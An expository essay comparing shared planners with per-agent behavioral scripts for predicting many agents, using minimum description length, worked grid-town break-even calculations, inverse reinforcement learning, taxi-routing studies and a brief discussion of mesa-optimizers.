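# When a Shared Planner Compresses Better than Per-Agent Behavioral Heuristics

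## Predicting many agents and measuring the length of a description

A system that predicts the behavior of many agents can store a record of what each agent tends to do, or it can store each agent's goal and one general method for working out what an agent with a given goal would do. Researchers in machine learning and statistics often compare such options by counting the bits each one takes up. They prefer the shorter, on the view that a compact account that still fits the data captures a real regularity in it. The comparison matters for AI safety because a training process that favors compact networks might produce one containing a planning procedure that nobody designed.

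Suppose a thousand commuters in a town drive to work every morning, and a predictor must give odds on which way each car will turn at every junction. The predictor could store a thousand routes, turn by turn, or it could store a street map, one route-finding program and a thousand workplace addresses, and compute the turns as they come up. An address is much shorter than a route, but the map and the program also take up space, and for three commuters they would hardly be worth storing. Calculating how many commuters would justify them first requires some definitions.

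### Policies, planners and goals

A commuter's *policy* is a rule that gives an action in every situation, such as turning left at a particular junction. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a policy as a function π from a set of states S to a set of actions A. The paper concerns a machine that tries to infer what a person wants by watching them, so it splits the policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) = π. Both assume a model of the world, such as a commuter's street map, which lists the states and actions and gives the state that each action leads to.

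Their planner is a more liberal thing than the everyday word suggests. Any mapping from reward functions to policies counts, even one that ignores the reward and returns the same policy every time, so a plain lookup table qualifies. That won't do for the present question, since "a planner gives the shortest description" would then be true of nearly anything. In what follows a *planner* is a procedure that takes a goal and a model of the world and works out a policy or an action by comparing possible courses of action. (The same policy can still come from several different pairs of planner and goal, which causes trouble later.)

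A reward function written out in full is longer than a policy, because R has an entry for every action in every state, while a policy has only one action per state. Replacing policies with reward functions therefore saves nothing by itself. It shortens the description when all the agents' rewards belong to one family, such as "reach address g as quickly as possible", and the address alone identifies each agent's reward. Here the address is the *goal parameter*, the part of a description that specifies what a particular agent is after. The predictor stores p and the family of rewards once, and only g changes from one commuter to the next.

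Real drivers don't always make the same turn in the same situation, so the predictor must assign a probability to each possible turn. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* defines a policy as giving the probability of each action in each state, which is the definition needed for counting bits.

### Habits and plans

Psychologists have argued for most of a century about whether animals plan. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the argument to Edward Tolman, who held that a rat in a maze learns something like a map. His rivals thought it learned only a series of responses to stimuli. In the modern version, behavior is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what an action leads to and the agent wants that result when it chooses. A habit is formed by past reward and continues regardless of what its result is now worth.

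Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward, makes the same distinction in its own terms. A model-based system uses its model of the world to build a tree of possible future actions and states, then searches the tree for the best branch. The computation required grows quickly with the depth of the tree. A model-free system instead looks up a cached value for each action, which estimates how well that action turns out in the long run. Lookup takes little computation, but the cached values can become inaccurate when the world changes, and the system can correct them only through new experience.

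*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Adams that separates the two. Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then removed the lever and paired the food with illness. When the lever came back, rats with moderate training stopped pressing it, but rats with extensive training continued.

Gershman and colleagues then asked how people predict a commuter. They showed 264 adults an agent taking the shortest way home from work, either twice or eight times, and then opened a shortcut on the map. Among those who had seen two trips, 94% expected the agent to take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. In a follow-up about a commuter named Bob, participants thought he was more likely to stick to his old road the longer he had driven it, but their estimates of that probability levelled off at about one half.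 So people do take habit into account when predicting others, but they are slow to do so. They may be too slow, since most participants in a virtual maze study that Gershman and colleagues cite missed half of the later shortcuts after only nine repetitions.

A stored list of routes and a route-finder give the same forecast on an ordinary morning, but their forecasts can differ when the map changes. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) describes a driver who turns into the usual road despite knowing that construction blocks it. Only the list of routes predicts this turn. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports some estimates that a third to one half of human behavior is habitual, so such cases may not be rare.

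*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating habits as cached values, because a cached value still records reward, while a habit proper only links a stimulus to a response. In its experiments, repeating a choice strengthened the habit, and this kind of habit had little relation to the value-based measures. The dispute matters less for the predictor's storage than for psychology. Here, a *habit* means a stored link from situation to action that an agent follows without working out the consequences, wherever the link came from.

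Whether a commuter follows a habit or plans each trip is separate from whether the predictor uses a list of turns or a planner. A predictor can use a planner to predict someone who stopped planning years ago, as long as the habit began as a sensible route and the streets haven't changed. It can also use a list of turns to predict someone who works out the route afresh each morning.

### Counting the bits

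The *description length* of some data is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data given that model. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes the sum as L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D the data, and the best hypothesis minimizes it. A model with its own rule for every driver on every date would reduce L(D|H) to nothing but make L(H) enormous. If the model instead treated all exits alike, L(H) would be small, but the data would take many more bits to state.

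*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes the sum as the length of a message from Alice to Bob. Both already have the inputs, which in the commuters' case are the cars' positions. Alice has to tell Bob which way each car turned. She uses a *two-part code*, first sending a model and then sending the turns in a code built from that model.

The model's probabilities determine the length of the second part. An event to which the model assigned probability q takes −log₂ q bits to encode. If a junction has four exits and the model rates them equally likely, each turn takes −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, and the exits can be encoded as 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the model had assigned probability 15/16 to the exit the driver took, the turn would take about 0.09 bits. If it had assigned that exit 1/64, the turn would take 6 bits.

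The logarithm arises because short codewords are scarce. Bob has to be able to tell where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality says that, under this restriction, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords cannot exceed 1. Code lengths are therefore constrained in the same way as probabilities, and a shorter codeword for one exit leaves less room for the others, just as a higher probability does. Fractions of a bit make sense for a long message, though they look odd for a single turn, because arithmetic coding turns the whole sequence into one number and wastes only a bit or two in total.

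A predictor's *log loss* is the sum of these −log₂ q terms over everything it had to predict, so it is already a code length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers train language models to minimize this quantity, and reports compression results with and without the model's own size. Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. But at two bytes per parameter the model itself takes up 14 gigabytes, and including them raised the figure to 1408.9%. For a small network with 3.2 million parameters, the figure rose only from 17.0% to 17.7%. Llama 2 predicted the text better, but the small network gave a much shorter total description of one gigabyte. Over a few hundred gigabytes of similar text, Llama 2 would give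 the shorter total. A route-finder also adds a fixed length to the description, which its better predictions can offset only if there are enough of them.

L(H) is the harder term to define. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so a careless choice of code makes the method arbitrary. The most general remedy is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some general-purpose programming language, that prints the object. Ten thousand digits that only repeat 0001 have very low complexity because one line of code prints them, whereas a list of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself.

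Kolmogorov complexity still depends on the language, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a fixed amount, however long the data. This is because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter has a fixed size. The constant stops mattering with enough data, but with little data it can determine which description is shorter, and Armstrong and Mindermann add that it can be arbitrarily large. For example, a route-finder takes only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for finding shortest paths, but it has to be written out in full in a language without one. The difference is negligible when describing a million commuters. For a dozen, the choice between these languages, neither of which is the correct one, may decide whether it is shorter to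 list the routes or to include the route-finder.

No program can find the shortest program for every body of data, so in practice people use restricted codes, which give upper bounds on the shortest length. Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't include running time, so a procedure that is short to write but slow to run, as planners often are, scores better than it would if time counted. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a two-part code that allows only programs that run within a time limit.

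Neural networks add further difficulties. Coding the weights requires rounding them, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts. They also say it is debated whether this style of reasoning holds for networks with far more parameters than their data require. According to Shaw and colleagues, parameter counts can greatly overstate a network's real complexity. They devised a better measure for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. On a small algorithmic task, this measure favored a compact solution they had built by hand, but standard training from a random start failed to find it.

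Habits can do well by this measure too. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built a simulated agent with two networks, one that solves tasks and a simpler one that compresses the solutions into a default policy. They trained it to navigate to either of two goals, one of which came up more often. The simpler network learned to ignore the cue for the goal, and when it had to act alone it always went to the more frequent goal. Leaving out the goal compressed well because there were only two and one was more common, but with a thousand different workplaces it would make the description much longer.

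### Two meanings of "amortize"

Accountants amortize a machine by spreading its price over its years of use, and the bits needed to describe a shared planner can be spread over its agents in the same way. Statisticians and machine learning researchers use "amortize" in a different sense. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) describes training a network once to go straight from data to answer. The training takes time, but each new answer then takes a small fraction of the time that a fresh calculation would. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the value that minimizes a certain function for any number X. The answer is always X², so storing that rule removes the need to search again for each X. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) covers the general case, in which a model learns the mapping from problems to solutions.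 The learned mapping does somewhat worse than solving each problem afresh, a difference that *Everything Is Prediction* calls the amortization gap.

The two meanings have opposite implications for the commuters, since sharing one route-finder among a thousand drivers is a reason to have it, while learning its answers in advance makes it unnecessary. From here on, "amortize" has only the accountant's meaning. Learning the answers in advance is called *compiling*, and it produces a *compiled policy*, a learned function that maps a situation and goal directly to an action. Many agents share this function, and it runs without search.

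### Three ways to predict the town

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of a training process to find functions with short descriptions. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) expect almost every training process to have some simplicity bias, whether from explicit penalties on the weights or from the network's architecture.

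*Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. A network that compared plans and picked the best by an internal standard would be a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because it runs no search.

If a planner were the shortest way to predict many people, simplicity bias would push training somewhat toward building the machinery of search. Whether it is the shortest depends on the alternatives. The *shared planner* stores the map and the route-finder once, plus an address for each commuter. A predictor with *separate scripts* stores a short program of routine steps for each commuter, such as "ring road to the third exit, then left at the school", and doesn't use the driver's destination. *Shared rules without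 search* work like signposts, turning a destination into an exit at each junction in the same way for every driver, without comparing routes. These rules need the same thousand addresses as the planner, so they can save as much on the individual commuters, and the comparison between the two depends on the size of the shared part and the accuracy of the forecasts.

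## The case for one planner shared by all agents

A shared planner takes up the same space whether it predicts three commuters or three million, while a file of individual habits grows with each commuter added. The case for the shared planner rests on this difference.

### The break-even number

Suppose there are N agents and storing one agent's habits takes h bits, including corrections for when the agent departs from them. Storing every agent separately then takes N·h bits.

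A shared planner takes a fixed K bits to describe, including the planning procedure and its model of the world, such as the street map. Each agent adds g bits for its goal parameter. The description has to reproduce what the agents actually did, so each agent also adds r bits of corrections for actions the planner doesn't predict. The total for N agents is K + N·g + N·r. In the two-part code, K + N·g is the length of the model, L(H), and N·r is the length of the data given the model, L(D|H).

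The planner gives the shorter description when

K + N·(g + r) < N·h,

which rearranges to

N > K / (h − g − r).

The right-hand side is the *break-even number*, the number of agents at which the total savings equal the fixed number of bits in the numerator. The denominator is the number of bits saved on each agent. Doubling K doubles the break-even number.

A large enough population can make up for a long planner, but not for one so inaccurate that its corrections cancel the saving on each agent. As r rises toward h − g, that saving shrinks to zero and the break-even number of agents grows without limit. When r equals h − g, each extra agent adds the same number of bits under both schemes, so the planner's description stays K bits longer however many agents there are. If r is larger still, every extra agent widens the gap.

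The shared planner can still compress better when r is not small for every agent. One extra bit per agent can mark whether the planner or a stored list covers that agent. A few erratic drivers then take about as many bits as they would have without the planner, and the break-even calculation applies to the remaining agents.

### A town of 400 cells

For example, suppose a town is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, where an agent can move north, east, south or west. Some neighboring cells have no street between them, so a planner needs a map. Each agent has one destination, which is equally likely to be any of the 400 cells, and always takes a shortest route to it. When more than one move begins a shortest route, every agent follows the same fixed rule, such as choosing whichever comes first in the order north, east, south, west. A planner that has the destination then predicts every move, so r is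 zero.

Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so a full table with a move for each of the 400 cells takes 800 bits. Specifying a destination takes log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits. A plausible guess for the planner and map together is 5,400 bits. The grid has 760 pairs of neighboring cells, so recording which pairs have a street between them takes 760 bits. The remaining 4,640 bits can hold 580 characters of ordinary text, enough for a short route-finding program in a common programming language.

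The planner saves 800 − 8.6 = 791.4 bits per agent, and 5,400 divided by 791.4 is about 6.8, so the planner gives the shorter description for 7 or more agents. At 7 agents the difference is small, with 5,600 bits for the tables and about 5,460 for the planner. For 1,000 agents, the tables take 800,000 bits and the planner about 14,000.

Comparing the planner with these tables favors the planner, however, because the tables list a move for every cell in town, including hundreds that the agent never enters. A description of observed behavior only has to cover the cells where the agent was seen. If the predictor has seen each agent in just 10 cells, listing the moves takes 20 bits, so the saving on each agent drops to 11.4 bits and the break-even number of agents rises to 476. For an agent seen in only four cells, the moves take 8 bits, which is less than the destination alone, so the planner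 would not shorten the description for any number of such agents.

Which of the two figures is right depends on what the description is for. Description length, as defined earlier, covers a model and some data, so 476 is the fair figure for ten observations per agent. But a list of ten moves doesn't predict the move in an eleventh cell, whereas the planner covers all 400 cells for the same 8.6 bits. Predicting these agents wherever they turn up requires the full tables or something equally informative, and the relevant figure is then closer to 7.

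The map has little effect on either break-even number. If the predictor already stores a map for another purpose, K falls to 4,640 bits and the break-even numbers fall to 6 and 409. A less compact program matters more. At ten times the assumed K, the break-even numbers rise to 69 and 4,756.

Some of the other assumptions favor the planner. A table with no pattern needs two bits per cell, but moves toward a single destination have plenty of pattern, so a compact script could describe them in fewer bits. Many agents with the same destination could also share one table.

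Differences in how agents break ties can greatly increase the break-even number. An agent going three cells east and four north can choose among 35 equally short routes. On a grid with no missing streets, two moves are equally good in every cell outside the destination's row and column, or 361 of the 400 cells. If each agent broke ties in its own way, the planner's description would need one more bit for each of those cells. With r at 361 bits, the break-even number for full tables rises from 7 to 13. For agents seen in ten cells, all with ties, r is 10 bits, the saving falls to 1.4 bits per agent, and the break-even number is 3,982.

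### Adding errors to the town

Now let the agents keep the common tie-breaking rule but stray from the shortest route. Suppose that they depart from the planner's forecast in a fraction e of cells, and that each of the other three moves is then equally likely. If the planner's probabilities match those frequencies, the average cost of a move is

−(1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) − e·log₂(e/3) bits.

At an error rate of 10% this comes to 0.63 bits, so r is 251 bits for a full table and 6.3 bits for ten observed cells. The same calculation at other rates gives these break-even numbers:

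| Moves that the planner mispredicts | Break-even, full table of 400 cells | Break-even, 10 cells seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 476 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,063 |
| 20% | 15 | 5,585 |
| 25% | 18 | none |

With full tables, a planner saves so many bits per agent that it is still worth storing for 18 agents when one in four of its forecasts is wrong. With ten observations per agent, it saves only 11.4 bits per agent before corrections. Corrections cancel that saving at an error rate of about 23%, and above that rate the lists are shorter even for a million agents.

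### Reward as the shortest definition of a task

The idea that a goal is shorter than the behavior it produces predates the worry about mesa-optimizers. It comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject in The Gradient, reports their view that a reward function, rather than a policy, is the shortest definition of a task and the one that transfers best to new settings.

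A reward function written out in full is longer than the policy it replaces, so it compresses behavior only if it has a shorter description. Many reward functions fit any given policy, including one that is zero everywhere and so makes all policies equally good. Among these, Ng and Russell's method favors rewards that put a wide gap between the agent's chosen action and the next best. It also penalizes the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero and so shortens the description. In one of their examples, a single state carries all the reward. Similarly, in the 400-cell town, a reward at one destination takes 8.6 bits to specify and determines 800 bits of moves.

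Researchers then more often assumed the claim than demonstrated it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes it as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning. The paper cites movement researchers who had found that simple rewards, usually designed by hand, could explain complicated arm movements.

Their own experiment gives the premise some support. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions, each with a 10% chance of carrying a reward. An expert planned optimally for those rewards, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. One learner tried to infer the weights of the 64 regions and plan from them. Another copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. Two more learned a single rule for each region.

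The learner that inferred rewards came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrated trips, far fewer than the other learners needed. The learners with one rule per region never matched the expert's performance, because a rule that ignores position within a region cannot reproduce the expert's policy.

A full table for this grid has 16,384 entries and takes 32,768 bits. The whole reward function takes under 100 bits, with about 30 to specify which regions carry rewards and 8 for each of the six or seven weights.

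Still, this was close to an ideal case for the planner. The expert did plan, and the researchers supplied the world model and the planning procedure, so the learner started with everything K covers. The researchers also counted demonstrations rather than bits. Their result shows that g can be very small when behavior comes from a few weights, but it doesn't show how many agents it would take to offset K.

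A second experiment is closer to the case of several agents sharing one planner. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. These included a "nice" style, which avoided collisions and kept to the right where possible, and a "nasty" one, which hit as many cars as it could. The same algorithm handled all five, using 15 weights to describe each style. The learned driving resembled the demonstrations, though the researchers judged this by eye because there was no true reward to compare with. Goal parameters can evidently be a short list of likes and dislikes instead of a destination.

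### One maze and no crowd

The argument entered AI safety with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. Some tasks call for a very complicated policy, but simplicity bias favors simple ones. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one of the work's five parts, concludes that training therefore favors a compressed form of the policy, such as a mesa-optimizer. The network then only has to contain a way of searching for the policy's details, not the details themselves.

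Their example is a learned algorithm that must output a path through a given maze. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn is long, but a general maze-solving program is fairly short. Training that selected for short programs might therefore produce an algorithm that can solve any maze, even if it had trained on only one.

In the notation above, this is the case N = 1. The maze is given as an input, so K covers only the solver, not a map. If the solver takes the 4,640 bits assumed for the town's route-finder, and each move takes 2 bits, the solver gives the shorter description once the path is longer than 2,320 moves. A long enough path can therefore justify a planner for one agent, where the earlier case needed many agents. A single commuter's trip in the town is far too short to do so, because with no streets missing, the shortest route between the two farthest points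 has 38 moves and takes 76 bits.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where tasks differ in their details but share a general structure. Chess, Go and shogi have too many possible positions to list, but one strategy, a tree search guided by rules of thumb, plays well from all of them. They doubt that compression would help at all with a classifier trained on random noise, which has no structure to share. Tic-tac-toe has structure but needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

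They also argue that because humans often act as optimizers, a system that predicts them may have to reason about optimization, and perhaps run "a process similar to human judgment". This is close to the idea of a shared planner, although the argument is based on what prediction requires rather than on description length.

None of this is an experimental result, and the maze passage gives no lengths for the path or the solver. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that the shortest program for a task would be an optimizer, but are less sure that realistic training would select one. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach a short program if the intermediate versions perform badly. They also expect any penalty on running time to disfavor search. The maze example therefore supports claims about which program is shortest much better than claims about which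 program training finds.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Whether a planner predicts real people well enough is an empirical question about r. Some evidence counts against simple planners. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite earlier research on 2,517 trips by 102 drivers, in which only 35% of the routes were the fastest according to commercial route-planning software. When they asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip, no route got more than eight votes in any of six situations, such as rush hour or after snow.

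A planner that assumes everyone wants the fastest route will therefore need many corrections. The alternative is to learn what drivers are minimizing. Ziebart and colleagues logged the GPS positions of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for three months, over more than 100,000 miles of driving. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments. Each segment had a cost that depended on features such as road type, speed category and number of lanes, and each turn had a cost too.

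In the model, drivers try, imperfectly, to keep the total cost of a trip low. A route with total cost C has a probability proportional to e^(−C), so routes of equal cost are equally likely, and one extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. Every route has some probability, so the model can still encode a driver's odd choice, though it takes more bits. Training adjusts the costs until the predicted routes match the real ones in average miles of highway, number of left turns and similar features. The researchers pooled the drivers and learned one set of costs from 80% of the routes. Only the origin and destination changed from trip to trip.

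They tested it on 55,725 decisions from the remaining routes, all at intersections with more than one option, and gave it the destination each time. They compared it with Markov models, which are based on how often drivers had taken each exit. Some conditioned on the road segments the driver had just traveled, and others on the area of the destination. The paper reports the average log probability of the drivers' choices in natural logarithms, so dividing its figures by ln 2 converts them to bits.

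| Method | Correct turns | Bits per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | 1.13 |
| Best Markov model using recent roads | 86.2% | 0.46 |
| Best Markov model using the destination | 85.8% | 0.46 |
| Planner | 91.0% | 0.35 |
| Planner with time of day and traffic reports | 93.2% | 0.29 |

The fairest comparison is between the planner's 91.0% and the Markov models' 86.2%, since neither used traffic reports. The gap was wider on whole routes, where the Markov models' best guess matched about 62% of the distance the driver traveled and the planner's matched 82.6%. A planner that just took the fastest route matched 72.5%, so planning helped even with no learned preferences.

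The Markov models became less accurate as their destinations became more specific. Accuracy was 85.8% when the whole map was one destination area, which is the same as ignoring the destination. It fell to 78.6% when the researchers divided the map into 1,600 areas, and to 59.3% with four million. A table with a separate entry for each combination of intersection and destination has too few examples for most entries. In the planner, a destination changes the forecast at every intersection without adding any entries, because the cost of a road doesn't depend on where the driver is going. Ziebart and colleagues call this the compactness advantage, and argue that a model with fewer numbers to learn can learn them more accurately from the same data.

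The study doesn't compare a shared planner with separate habits, though, because the Markov models also pooled all 25 drivers. A separate table for each driver would have had about a twenty-fifth of the data, so it would probably have predicted worse, unless the drivers' habits were very distinctive.

The figures also take the destination as known, but a description of the trips has to state it, and picking one segment out of 300,000 takes up to 18.2 bits. Another test in the paper uses 1,881 withheld routes. If the 55,725 decisions came from about that many trips, there were some 30 per trip, and the planner saved 3 to 5 bits per trip compared with the best Markov model. That is much less than it takes to state a destination. Taxi drivers are a hard case for the planner because almost every trip has a new destination. A commuter's destination needs stating only once, and at the same rate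 the savings would cover the bits for stating it in four to six trips, although a driver who repeats a trip is also easier to predict from habit.

The length of the planner is also uncertain. To allow for qualities of a road that the map doesn't record, the researchers let the cost of each segment vary separately, which adds up to 300,000 numbers, with a penalty to keep them small. A companion paper, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), suggests that most of the accuracy doesn't depend on these numbers. It describes routes by only 22 road and turn features, and its planner's best guess covered 78.8% of the distance traveled. The two papers split the trips differently for their tests, so the figures are only roughly comparable. At 16 bits each, the 22 weights take 352 bits, a tiny amount compared with the map.

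The same paper shows that r depends on how a planner allows for mistakes. When the planner assigned probabilities turn by turn, according to the best route still available after each turn, the average log probability of a route was −7.91. Assigning probabilities to whole routes instead raised the average to −6.85, saving about 1.5 bits per route. Both versions used the same drivers and destinations.

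### Newer evidence from Seoul

Researchers have since made the shared part of such models much larger. In *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) studied 131,792 car trips in three districts of Seoul. They start from the same difficulty as the taxi study, citing research in which only 40% to 60% of travelers took the quickest path. They use one shortest-path program for everybody and give each trip its own weights for the roads.

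A neural network estimates the cost of each of 14,769 road links to the driver, using how the driver accelerated, braked and steered on earlier days, the time and endpoints of the trip, and the state of traffic. The program then finds the lowest-cost path. Training through a shortest-path program is difficult because a small change in costs usually leaves the path unchanged but sometimes switches it abruptly to another. Kim and colleagues address this by adding random disturbances to the costs and measuring how the resulting paths differ.

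The method reproduced real routes better than five existing models did, even though the scoring favored two of them by letting each generate thirty routes for each pair of endpoints and counting only the one closest to the driver's actual route. This result is good evidence that a shared planner can handle drivers who disagree about the best route. It is weak evidence against habits, because most of the five models also assume that drivers weigh up the drawbacks of each route. Personal taste no longer adds to r, and it adds little to g because the network infers it from records of earlier driving. It adds to K instead, because K now includes the network, which is probably far longer than the route-finder.

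The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) compares copying a traveler's next action with learning a reward and replanning. Copying is fast, needs no planner at run time, and suits predictions close to the existing data. But one wrong prediction can put the simulated driver on a street with no examples, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Replanning extends to new destinations, and the review mentions industrial systems that do it on road graphs with hundreds of millions of states. But it works only if the learned reward reflects a stable preference. If the reward also reflects last year's congestion or the layout of one city, it will give misleading predictions elsewhere, and Tran and colleagues find limited evidence so far on transfer between road networks.

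They also warn that a model can match observed routes without recovering what travelers want. In the Seoul study, many different sets of road costs produce the same shortest path, so the study keeps the costs near average travel times. A shared planner can therefore shorten the description even when its costs differ from the ones drivers weigh.

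## The case for a separate script or habit for each agent

The tables for the 400-cell town were long because they listed a move for every cell. People who favor storing each agent's habits usually mean something much shorter, like a driver's routine of following the ring road to the third exit. *When Other People Feel Like “Robots”*, by Ullman and Bass, gives the example of a coffee shop employee who asks a customer about milk. The employee is following a script, so an observer has no web of beliefs and desires to uncover. Ullman and Bass's research paper, *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, reports two studies of how people detect such behavior, with 4,528 participants in total.

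Routine seems to fill much of the day. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia to report, six times a day for a week, what they were doing, how habitual it was and whether they intended it. Habit started 65% of the behaviors, and people carried out 88% of them habitually. On this view, anyone who models these people as rational planners starts with the wrong model and then has to correct it for every lapse.

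### Short routines and repeated corrections

This means a small h and a large r in the break-even formula. Suppose a commuter in the town makes a daily trip of 20 moves in three straight stretches. A script describes each stretch with 2 bits for the direction and 4.3 bits for a length of up to 20 cells, or about 19 bits for the whole trip. The planner needs only the destination, which takes 8.6 bits. If its forecasts are always right, it saves 10.3 bits per commuter, and the savings from 524 commuters offset the planner's own 5,400 bits.

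Suppose each commuter makes one turn that the planner doesn't predict. Correcting the forecast takes about 5.9 bits per commuter, with 4.3 to specify which of the 20 moves was wrong and 1.6 to pick one of the other three directions. This raises the break-even number to 1,224 commuters. Correcting two turns takes 11.8 bits per commuter, more than the planner saved, so the scripts are shorter for any number of commuters.

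Only regular departures help the scripts in this way. If a driver always goes past the bakery, the script includes that detour and needs no correction. But neither the script nor the planner can predict a turn missed at random, so h grows along with r. The 19-bit script also covers only the trip from home to work, while the planner covers trips from anywhere.

### Writing a program for each agent

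In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) based a predictor called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables) on the script view. They point out that when someone steps into a crosswalk, a driver doesn't need to infer where the person is ultimately going, because the usual crosswalk routine is enough.

ROTE first gives a large language model a record of what an agent did in each situation. The model then writes up to 30 short Python programs that might have produced the behavior. ROTE tells the model to write concise code that runs quickly and to treat the agent as a finite state machine, a program with a few internal states, such as "patrol" and "chase", and rules for switching between them. The instructions are the same when the real agent is a sophisticated planner.

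ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. If λ is a program and h is the record of situations oᵢ and actions aᵢ, then

p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) · ∏ p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ).

The action a program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. If a program predicts none of 20 actions correctly, ROTE has the language model replace it, at most twice. ROTE then runs the remaining programs on the current situation, adds up the weights for each possible action, and forecasts the action with the most weight.

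This is close to choosing the shortest two-part code. For example, with six possible actions and ε set at 0.1, a correct prediction has probability 0.9 and each wrong action has probability 0.02. Each miss divides a program's weight by 45, equivalent to adding 5.5 bits of corrections. A program with two misses beats one with none only if its prior probability is more than 2,025 times higher, which requires a description at least 11 bits shorter.

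There are two differences, though. ROTE's prior p(λ) is the probability that the language model writes the program after seeing the agent's actions, so a receiver who didn't already have those actions couldn't use it to decode the program. The receiver would also need the language model, and Jha and colleagues mainly used one with 16 billion parameters. The separate scripts are short partly because they all rely on the model's large store of knowledge about code and grid worlds. If that store counted toward the predictor's length, it would be far larger than any route-finder.

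In the reported results, shorter programs tended to predict more accurately, even though the weighting has no explicit term for length. That fits the general case for simplicity, but it doesn't favor scripts over planners.

### Patrols, people and household robots

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated environments. *Construction* is a small grid with walls and colored blocks, where an agent can stay put, move in four directions or interact with a block. The researchers wrote ten agents by hand and recorded 100 runs of 50 steps for each. They also had ten people act out the same ten behaviors from a description, without seeing the code. *Partnr* simulates a robot doing household chores, such as clearing up toys. The agents there were language models, and the task was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

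The table compares ROTE with three other methods. Behavior cloning trains a neural network to imitate recorded actions. AutoToM uses a language model to suggest what an agent might want and believe, then uses *inverse planning* to find which of these goals and beliefs would best explain the agent's actions. Direct prompting asks a language model for the next action. The table gives each method's best result with any of three language models. The *Construction* figures are for forecasts up to ten steps ahead, and the chance column assumes that every action is equally likely to be guessed.

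| Behavior to predict | Chance | Inverse planning | Direct prompting | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written agents in *Construction* | 16.7% | 20.2% | 34.0% | 52.2% |
| People in *Construction* | 16.7% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 32.9% |
| Language model agents in *Partnr* | 5.3% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 53.7% |

The paper shows behavior cloning's scores only in charts, where ROTE was significantly more accurate in every comparison.

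ROTE leads by a wide margin, but its 32.9% accuracy gives little compression. Stating one of six actions takes 2.58 bits without any model. With the noise model above and ε matched to the error rate, a predictor that is right 32.9% of the time reduces that to 2.47 bits. Over 30 actions, this would save about 3 bits, far fewer than a program would take to state. A real description would save more, because it could use the agent's true position at every step instead of guessing ten steps ahead. At 52.2% accuracy, the saving is about half a bit per action.

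In another test, ROTE watched an agent for 20 steps, then predicted its next ten actions in a different layout without revising its programs. It was less accurate than in the original layout but still beat all three rivals. A script such as "go left until you hit a wall" works in any room, whereas a list of moves tied to particular cells would be useless after such a change. A good script therefore avoids the weakness of the lists in the 400-cell town, which were no help with an eleventh cell.

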